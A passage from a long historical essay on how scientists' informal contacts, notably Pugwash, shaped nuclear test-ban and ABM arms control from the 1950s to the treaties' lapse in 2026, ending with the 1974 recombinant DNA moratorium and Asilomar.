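The two lines meet at about 45 kilotons, but at one kiloton they are 0.55 magnitude units apart. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so this gap changes the number that could hide a one-kiloton test by a factor of about 3.5. The 1958 conference had estimated that number at 10,000 a year worldwide. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists estimated 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000.

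The delegations also argued about a theory from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. If that was right, a state could hide an explosion 20 times as large as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect, or might strengthen the signal. The physicist Hans Bethe defended the theory even though he strongly supported arms control, so the American scientists were not simply arguing for the policy they preferred.

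Still, Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had been told to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for each side to interpret them in line with its government's fears. The political scientist Robert Gilpin blamed Soviet trickery in 1962, but Burr and Montford note that the American claim about how far the 1958 report had understated the difficulty turned out to be wrong. In Haas's terms, these seismologists and physicists were not an epistemic community, because they shared disciplines but not standards for judging evidence.

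### The deadlock over inspections

If instruments could not always tell a bomb from an earthquake, inspectors would have to visit the site. The negotiators came fairly close to a deal in the spring of 1960. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which would have been subject to a moratorium. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the Paris summit collapsed. That August, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections a year, while the United States proposed 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. The Soviet Union had by then broken the existing moratorium on testing, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

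American officials chose 20 inspections a year because they wanted to sample about 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies roughly 100 such events a year. They later decided that eight to ten inspections would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

Khrushchev objected to more than the number of inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The biologist Matthew Meselson gave a Harvard audience the same explanation in November 1962, saying that the Russians regarded secrecy as compensation for American superiority in missile numbers (Bevard 1962). Coe and Vaynman later described this trade-off between transparency and security. It suggests that better seismology alone would not have been enough.

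Some Pugwash participants looked for a way around the trade-off. Brennan, an American strategist, suggested in Cambridge that inspectors could count mobile missiles safely if their reports reached home only after a delay. By then the missiles would have moved, so an attacker would know how many there were but not where to aim. Brennan thought most of the Soviet participants had missed the point. Lev Artsimovich, a leading Soviet physicist, understood the idea, called it ingenious but not very important, and left with the sketches in his pocket. Brennan did not expect the idea to come up in the official talks in the foreseeable future.

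### The black boxes

The best-known Pugwash proposal was for a large network of automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". Three American and three Soviet scientists recommended it in a statement at the tenth conference, in London in September 1962. According to FAS (1962), the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter for that November, the equipment would be unmanned and sealed, and an international authority would periodically collect the boxes and analyse the records. The scientists wrote that, with so much more data, the control commission "will need to request very few on-site inspections".

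The boxes were attractive because they could have reduced the number of inspections needed. Suppose nearby stations had cut the unidentified events from 100 a year to 15. Three inspections, the number Moscow had once offered, would then have covered 20 percent of them, the same share as the original American quota. The boxes would also have spared the Soviet Union a permanent foreign staff at control posts.

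American officials were concerned that nobody had yet shown that such a station could be made tamper-proof. They also still wanted mandatory inspections, whereas Moscow preferred inspection "by invitation". According to FAS, American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to control posts and inspections. Pugwash added the public support of Soviet scientists.

Moscow soon showed repeated interest, and in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, Khrushchev offered to accept automatic stations, or "black boxes", at three places in the Soviet Union and two or three inspections a year. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published in March 1963, the black boxes and the concessions on both sides had made a settlement seem possible. The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three, and the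 talks stalled again.

### The 1963 treaty

Burr and Montford explain the eventual agreement without reference to seismology. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and increased their interest in a ban, but did not resolve the dispute over inspectors. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged secret messages, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised warmly. The three governments then turned to a proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground. Washington had proposed this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it until late spring 1963. Other states could detect tests in those three environments from outside the testing country, so no government had to admit inspectors.

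Each side also had its own reasons. Kennedy wanted to isolate China, which was about to build a bomb. Khrushchev's quarrel with Beijing was getting worse, and Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev had the same aim. Moscow also worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. The negotiators agreed on a text within weeks, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on condition that the White House meet their demands on further testing and national means of monitoring.

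The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, a considerable gain for public health, though France and China kept testing above ground for years. It did little to slow the arms race. Underground testing became routine, and the next limit, a 1974 treaty between Washington and Moscow, allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons.

### How much did Pugwash contribute?

The evidence that Pugwash helped comes largely from two American officials. Founders Pledge reports that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough because of the black boxes. Founders Pledge concedes that nobody used the boxes, but argues that they helped to advance deadlocked talks. Wiesner and Seaborg knew the American side of the negotiations, but Wiesner had taken part in a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, so he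 was not a neutral judge.

The early steps in this account are reasonably well supported. Scientists from both sides discussed the idea and published it, and the Soviet leader offered a version of it before the end of the year. But the Cuban missile crisis happened between the London conference and Khrushchev's letter, and the two or three inspections in that letter were no more than Moscow had offered in 1960, before it withdrew the offer. The sequence of events alone doesn't show whether Khrushchev moved because Soviet scientists had endorsed the boxes, because the crisis had frightened him, or both.

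The Pugwash proposal for the boxes can't be clearly linked to the final agreement, because the governments left underground tests out of the ban, and those were the only tests for which they needed the boxes. That solution had been available since 1959 and did not come from Pugwash. The boxes proposal may have kept the negotiations alive until the leaders were ready, but this is hard to check.

Participants were already disputing the proposal's history in 1962. Russell mentioned the black boxes in a letter to the *New York Times*, and Henry Kissinger, who had been in Cambridge, replied. Rotblat then wrote to the editor, calling the matter one of "checking records" and disagreeing with Kissinger's comments, according to the Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 117635*.

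Historians have since become less concerned with who deserves credit. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, study how Pugwash scientists dealt with the Cold War states as well as what they achieved as a transnational actor. That seems the right approach, because official and unofficial roles overlapped. Brennan's list of participants in Cambridge includes William Penney, who had led the British delegation at the 1959 technical talks, and a Riznichenko, apparently the Soviet seismologist who had argued with the Americans there over which stations to trust. Dyson found that the working group closest to the official negotiations "degenerated into a dogged defense of official positions", while his own group, on a more distant subject, talked freely. This is a problem for organisers, because governments may most need help on the topics that participants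 are least free to discuss.

On this evidence, Pugwash probably made it easier for Moscow to propose a compromise on monitoring, but it did not produce the 1963 treaty.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Governments paid for much of the science that followed. According to Barth, the Pentagon increased federal funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The political opening came in the 1980s through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that he accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he unilaterally halted Soviet tests, and he later extended the halt through 1986.

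Velikhov met the American physicist Frank von Hippel that October at a conference in Copenhagen. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site. The NRDC had got foreign scientists with their own instruments onto Soviet soil, which American diplomats had failed to do since 1958.

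The stations were few, and the Soviet side required the Americans to switch them off during Soviet tests, which resumed in February 1987. The stations also could not have caused the moratorium, because Gorbachev had announced it almost a year before the first station opened. They may have helped him extend it, since he could point to them when critics said that no one could verify a Soviet promise.

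The episode fits Evangelista's argument about closed and open states quite well. An adviser the Soviet leader listened to could get foreigners into a closed military region within months. In the United States, the same scientists had to persuade both an administration that did not want a ban and a divided Congress, and the country kept testing until 1992.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share seismic data. Governments appointed its members, so this was official expert work rather than track two. The group worked out which stations a global network would need, what each should report and how quickly the data could travel. It did not have to decide whether a ban was desirable or whether any particular state was cheating.

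They then tested their designs in three large trials. In 1984 stations around the world exchanged basic measurements over the telecommunications lines that weather services used. In 1991 they also exchanged the recorded waveforms, so that analysts elsewhere could check the readings. In the third trial, which began in January 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington. Governments were by then negotiating a comprehensive ban, and the negotiators could use this working system as a model.

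The scientists of 1959 had to interpret disputed data in the middle of a negotiation, but the group had almost twenty years to agree on methods before anyone needed its conclusions. National institutes maintained the expertise during that time. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* describes how one such institute, Norway's NORSAR, adapted its research to changing political and technical requirements over more than 50 years. The group did not cause the negotiations, however. For most of its existence, the main powers did not want the treaty it was preparing for, and its work became useful only after the Cold War had ended.

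### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and the negotiations ended there in August 1996 without it, mainly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly instead, which adopted it on 10 September, an unusual route that IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes. (IPPNW, the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, is a medical movement that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.)

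The 1996 treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states with nuclear technology named in its text ratify it. The 1963 treaty needed ratification by only its three original signatories and took effect within about two months. The 1996 rule has a rationale, since a ban that left out a nuclear power might not restrain the others, but it also lets any one of the 44 states block the treaty.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, as Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, reports, and 188 have signed. Nine of the required 44 are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

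- The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The United States has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Opponents doubted that the treaty could be verified and that the United States could keep its arsenal reliable without testing. Better monitoring addresses only the first doubt. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said it was restoring parity with the United States, a reason unrelated to monitoring.

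Even so, a preparatory commission in Vienna has been building the monitoring system since 1997. Its head, Robert Floyd, described the state of the work to Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities are ready. They monitor seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Russia hosts 32 of them. It completed the last one in December 2023, just after revoking its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than one kiloton.

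On-site inspections, which the negotiators of 1963 could not agree on, are the part of the verification system that does not yet work, because the commission can carry them out only once the treaty is in force. Until then, it has to rehearse them. When Floyd gave the interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were searching for evidence of an imaginary test in Namibia.

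In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. IPPNW maintains that all the signatories are complying. Very small explosions are the hardest for distant instruments to detect, and inspectors, who might help settle the question, have no right to visit the sites. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems also threaten the monitoring.

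For now, restraint depends mostly on voluntary national moratoriums, which have held better than the treaty's legal status would suggest. Floyd told the General Assembly that states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. But a government can end a moratorium with an announcement. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged the nuclear powers to keep their moratoriums and said that Russia would respond in kind to any test. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Ulyanov thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

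## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the arms agreements that followed it

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. The evidence that Pugwash influenced this treaty is stronger than for the test ban, because several participants recalled who had persuaded whom. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left it, and two later arms treaties have since ended.

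### Why scientists objected to missile defence

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought this was a mistake even if the interceptors worked. An attacker can overwhelm a defence by adding warheads, which usually costs less than adding interceptors. Each new defence would therefore lead the other side to enlarge its arsenal. Later in the decade, engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile, which made adding warheads cheaper still. Physicists also expected fairly simple countermeasures, such as decoys, to fool the interceptors.

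They also worried that defences would give an advantage to whichever side struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 200. If one side launched all 1,000 in a surprise attack, 800 would get through. If those destroyed 80 percent of the other side's warheads, only 200 would be left for retaliation, and the attacker's interceptors could stop them all. In a crisis, each government would therefore have a reason to attack first.

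In the same example, an extra 200 interceptors on one side would give the other a reason to build 1,000 more warheads. To be sure of landing 200 warheads in retaliation, the victim would need 400 to survive the first strike, and therefore 2,000 in total rather than 1,000. The actual effect would have been smaller, because real interceptors miss and missile submarines are hard to destroy in a first strike.

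### The argument reaches Soviet scientists

At a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against building missile defences around cities. His co-authors were Carl Kaysen, until recently the deputy national security adviser, and Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that they showed it to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. The delegation's head, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told them over breakfast that the paper was "completely crazy". He said people in Moscow kept asking him for protection from American missiles, and the Americans tried not to laugh when he added that a Soviet government that refused it would not get a single vote at the next election.

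That summer Gell-Mann attended a particle physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. Millionshchikov, who did not work on particle physics, searched the cafeteria for him, reminded him of the paper, told him "it's not so crazy", and left. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann concludes that somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment.

Gell-Mann told this story in 1997, and it leaves some doubt about what had changed. A joke about losing votes in a one-party state suggests that Millionshchikov was partly reciting the official line at breakfast, so he may have needed less persuading than the story implies. At Dubna he could have been reporting that he had changed his mind, that officials had changed theirs, or that he was now free to speak. Evangelista found that Millionshchikov had attended more informal meetings with Americans between the breakfast and Dubna. Two Americans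 who met him before and after those meetings thought they had made him more sympathetic.

Accounts of the timing differ too. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, places the key conversations in 1964 and adds that the Americans were already proposing a treaty. Von Hippel (2013) describes a 1980s letter to American colleagues in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. Both dates may be right if some of the Soviet scientists took longer to persuade.

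### From the scientists to the Soviet leadership

The discussions continued in a smaller body, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which grew out of Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, led the American side. HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, calls the group and Pugwash together an "epistemic community" and credits them with a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence. The Soviet members did not all agree, though. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences, and a military official from his delegation argued against them. Soviet government officials attended the study group's meeting that December, so by then the group was closer to track 1.5 than track two.

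Some of the Soviet scientists had influence with their government. Von Hippel names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the physicist Brennan had met in Cambridge, as the two who helped persuade it. In an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Joseph Rotblat said that the Academy was very powerful and partly responsible for military research. According to Evangelista, only a handful of leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, decided the Soviet position, and Pugwash scientists could reach them directly or through respected superiors. He also thinks that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported on it to the leadership.

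Evangelista found little record of a scientist putting the argument to a leader. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, an interviewer's notes from the years when he was researching the book, records that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Because of Soviet secrecy, the missing papers are weak evidence that no such conversation happened, but they can't support the claim that one did.

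Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a draft report from September 1972, found in Millionshchikov's papers, that reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash for the Academy's leadership. It said the meetings mattered because participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies handling the same problems. This is good evidence that the Soviet participants saw informing their government as part of their job. The report also lists six agreements, including the 1963 test ban, as results of Pugwash proposals, but it is less useful as evidence of that influence because Millionshchikov was describing the achievements of a movement in which he was a leading figure.

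The order of events raises a further problem, because three years after the message at Dubna the Soviet prime minister, Kosygin, had still not accepted the argument, whatever Millionshchikov had meant. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him to accept limits at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin refused and said that missile defence saved lives. *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, by the physicist Gell-Mann, places this meeting in 1965 and blames the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia for delaying an agreement. The invasion did postpone the talks from 1968 to late 1969, but Kosygin had already rejected limits the year before it.

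### What the meetings can take credit for

By the time of the negotiations, Soviet diplomats were using the strategic argument in public and in private. They may have believed it, or they may have been using terms they knew the Americans would like. Supporters of track two hope for six distinct things, and the case supports some of them much better than others.

| What supporters hope for | Support from the ABM case |
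|---|---|
| Participants work out new policy ideas together | None. The Americans brought the argument with them. |
| Participants change their minds | Strong, at least for Millionshchikov. |
| They would not have changed their minds anyway | Weak. Face-to-face talks let Americans argue from Soviet interests, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view through reading and their own thinking. |
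| Participants influence their government | Weak. They had access and motive, but almost no record shows them using it. |
| The two sides share information and build trust | None for exchanging government information. Strong for trust among the scientists, though it probably did not spread to officials. |
| The talks advance a solution both sides can accept | Weak. Both governments accepted limits, but they had other reasons to do so. |

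The rival explanation rests on those other reasons. Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, and by the early 1970s the leaders' technical advisers may all have been pessimistic about them. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms agreement with Washington. If they thought interceptors would not work, they could get that agreement by giving up a weapon they did not expect to have, without accepting any theory about first strikes. Evangelista himself lists rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War among the influences on cooperation. But he argues that these reasons were not decisive, because enough optimism about the technology survived in Moscow.

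The available evidence does not settle whether his optimism is justified. If it is, the scientists' advice could have tipped the decision. Even then, Soviet leaders would also have heard the argument from American officials, as Kosygin did at Glassboro.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration also had mixed motives, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at once. Its missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so the administration was trading away something that Congress might have cancelled.

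Pugwash therefore probably changed a few influential minds and gave Soviet leaders another reason to accept limits they already had some reason to want. That is more than it achieved with the test ban, and it fits Adler's account of how arms control ideas reached Moscow.

### A treaty that satellites could check

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each.

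Each side used its own satellites and other instruments to check that the other was complying, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with these instruments or deliberately hide anything from them. This method suited missile defences, which need enormous radars that take years to build. A satellite could spot a forbidden radar long before it was ready and reveal little else that would help an attacker, so the negotiators avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that had complicated the test ban talks.

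The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission for questions that satellite pictures could not answer. Delegates from the two governments met there privately at least twice a year, but the commission could not issue rulings. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. Years of discussion between the two governments did not resolve the matter. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, under Gorbachev, and then agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the dispute because the United States complained but chose not to withdraw.

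For a long time, both sides also gave up fairly little by staying in the treaty. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of it becoming operational, because it was expensive and would not have stopped a large attack. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, which the treaty allowed. The number of Soviet warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, so the treaty did not end the arms race in offensive weapons. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow promises applies here because neither country gave up a defence that worked.

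The treaty had no end date. Either party could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and no court or commission could review that decision.

### Missile defence returns

President Reagan's plan for a space-based defence, announced in 1983 and nicknamed "Star Wars", threatened the bargain. In their letter, the Soviet scientists asked whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Gorbachev then refused to cut offensive missiles unless Reagan kept his programme within the treaty. Reagan would not promise this, and by the end of 1986 the negotiations had stalled.

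Experts outside government offered Moscow a way round this. In April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told an audience in Moscow that if both sides reduced their missiles, Congress and the public would lose interest in Star Wars, Reagan's missile defence programme. The Soviet Union therefore needed no further legal assurances before agreeing to reductions, he argued. After returning from internal exile in December 1986, the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov also said that Gorbachev should go ahead with reductions, because the programme would never produce a militarily significant defence. According to von Hippel (2017), the Soviet leadership adopted this view two weeks later.

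The timing alone can't show that Sakharov's support caused the decision. Two weeks is a short time for a dissident's argument to reach the Politburo, Stone had made a similar argument almost two years earlier, and Gorbachev badly needed an agreement. Sakharov's support may have made the change easier to defend at home. The change led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987.

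### The American exit in 2002

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it was unclear who the other party to the ABM Treaty was. The encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* describes a 1997 memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as successors and allowed them one missile-defense site among them. The memorandum never took effect, so American critics could argue that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union.

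Other opponents disputed the strategic case for the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* argued that defences would strengthen stability and would not make nuclear war more likely. It proposed that Washington and Moscow replace the treaty with a softer executive agreement, under which they would inform each other about their defence programmes but face no limits on them.

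President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in June 2002. He said the country had to be able to defend itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea and Iran. The original case for the treaty assumed two huge arsenals. A few interceptors might well stop an attack by a state with only a few missiles, and such a state could not respond by building a thousand more. So an American could accept everything Gell-Mann had said in 1964 and still think the treaty no longer suited the threat. Russian officials replied that interceptors built against Iran could later grow in number and threaten Russia.

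President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as an emergency. Russia did abandon START II the day after the American withdrawal took effect. That 1993 treaty would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it had never entered into force.

### The INF Treaty and New START

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because any missile found is a violation. The parties destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and allowed on-site inspections, which Moscow had resisted since the 1950s. Evangelista counts the withdrawal of these missiles and the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of transnational activists. Like the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty had its own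 commission for disputes and much the same withdrawal clause.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because the destruction work was long finished. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe could themselves fire cruise missiles. Russia could make this charge only because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Years of talks did not resolve the dispute. American officials also pointed out that China, which was not a party to the INF Treaty, had built many missiles of the range it banned. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August.

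After this, only New START still limited the two largest arsenals. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- no more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side;
- no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- no more than 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not;
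- up to 18 inspections a year.

New START had a fixed term of ten years, which the parties could extend once by up to five. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it in 2021, days before it would have expired. The pandemic had already stopped inspections, and they did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Moscow suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. Without inspections, each side had to judge the other mainly from its own intelligence for the treaty's last six years. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

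| Agreement | In force | How the parties checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites and other national means | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | National means, and inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a violation |
| START I | 1994–2009 | National means and inspections | It expired, and New START followed |
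| START II | Never | Not applicable | Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | Few measures of its own | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | National means, and inspections until 2020 | It expired without a replacement |

### What the exits have in common

Undetected cheating did not end any of the three main treaties. The United States' decision in 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty was not a response to a Soviet or Russian violation. In the INF dispute, American intelligence detected what it believed was cheating, but the two governments could not agree on the facts or on a remedy. New START lost its inspections as relations collapsed. Even when good verification shows that the other side is complying, a government may leave a treaty it no longer considers worth keeping.

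In each case Washington had come to worry about countries outside the agreement. It wanted defences against North Korea and Iran in 2001, was concerned about China's missiles by 2019, and in 2026 refused to replace New START without China. The United States and the Soviet Union had made rules only for themselves, at a time when no other state had large missile forces. This made the bargain simpler, but a third country could undermine it without breaking any promise.

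The governments also left lawfully. The withdrawal clauses let each government decide when to leave, and New START had an end date, so it would lapse if they did nothing. A fixed term was not obviously worse than an open-ended one, since the open-ended treaties ended too, but it made a treaty's survival depend on who held office at the deadline. In 2021, for example, a new American president agreed to extend New START within weeks of taking office.

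Haas expected institutions that experts helped build to sustain cooperation after power shifted, but these cases give that view little support. The commissions consisted of delegates from the quarrelling governments and had no independent staff who could have kept cooperation going. Many American physicists still opposed missile defence in 2001, but their opposition made no difference. Still, the ABM Treaty survived Reagan's enthusiasm for missile defences and a proven Soviet violation, so it was slightly less fragile than an explanation based only on state interests would suggest.

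Pugwash (2026) argues that the end of one treaty after another has also encouraged other nuclear states to modernise or enlarge their arsenals. That is plausible, but China began expanding its arsenal well before New START expired.

### What restraint remains

When New START ended, the two governments had reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). If the deal existed, it led to nothing public. Chernenko reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The report also cited a source who said the two countries were not discussing the subject. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of any treaty framework extremely dangerous. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống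 nguy hiểm*, which relayed the Russian state broadcaster RT, Moscow had proposed observing the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but received no answer.

Since New START expired, the United States and Russia can each legally put more warheads on their existing missiles. Their 1988 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches did not expire with New START. Both countries also remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges them to pursue disarmament in good faith but sets no numerical limits.

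On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and, according to the White House statement quoted in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel. The three leaders announced no limits on weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who thought the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

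A three-way treaty is hard to design because the arsenals are so unequal. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any ceiling. Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals. Evangelista doubts how far the Cold War experience applies to China. Soviet and American leaders reached agreements when their forces were roughly equal and the Soviet economy was in relative decline, whereas China's economy is growing relative to the American one. Contacts between Chinese and American experts are also much more common than Soviet-American ones were, so he thinks meetings between arms control scientists are less special. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the sort of access to their leaders that Millionshchikov had.

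## Biological weapons and genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species while diplomats in Geneva were trying to ban germ weapons and poison gas. The resulting rules were very different. The agency that funded American genetic engineers gave them detailed safety rules. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The treaty on chemical weapons came only in 1993, but it has inspectors and an organisation that employs them.

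### The moratorium of 1974

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and Pollack feared it might cause cancer in people. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

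Other researchers continued, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene that the bacteria could copy and use. Several scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president asked Berg for help. In July 1974 Berg and a small group published an open letter asking researchers to pause some work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until an international conference had assessed the risks.

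The letter was fairly narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, it called for a halt to two types of experiments: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. It asked for caution, not a halt, in joining animal DNA to plasmids. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but all of them observed the moratorium. Their compliance is hard to verify because nobody was inspecting laboratories. Complying was also fairly easy, since the conference was only seven months away.

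### What the scientists agreed, and what they left out

About 150 scientists from around the world met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had four days and very little data, but the lawyers gave them a reason to agree. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists that others would step in if the scientists did not take the lead.

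The participants decided that the research should resume under strict rules, though several prominent scientists objected loudly. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They also thought some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

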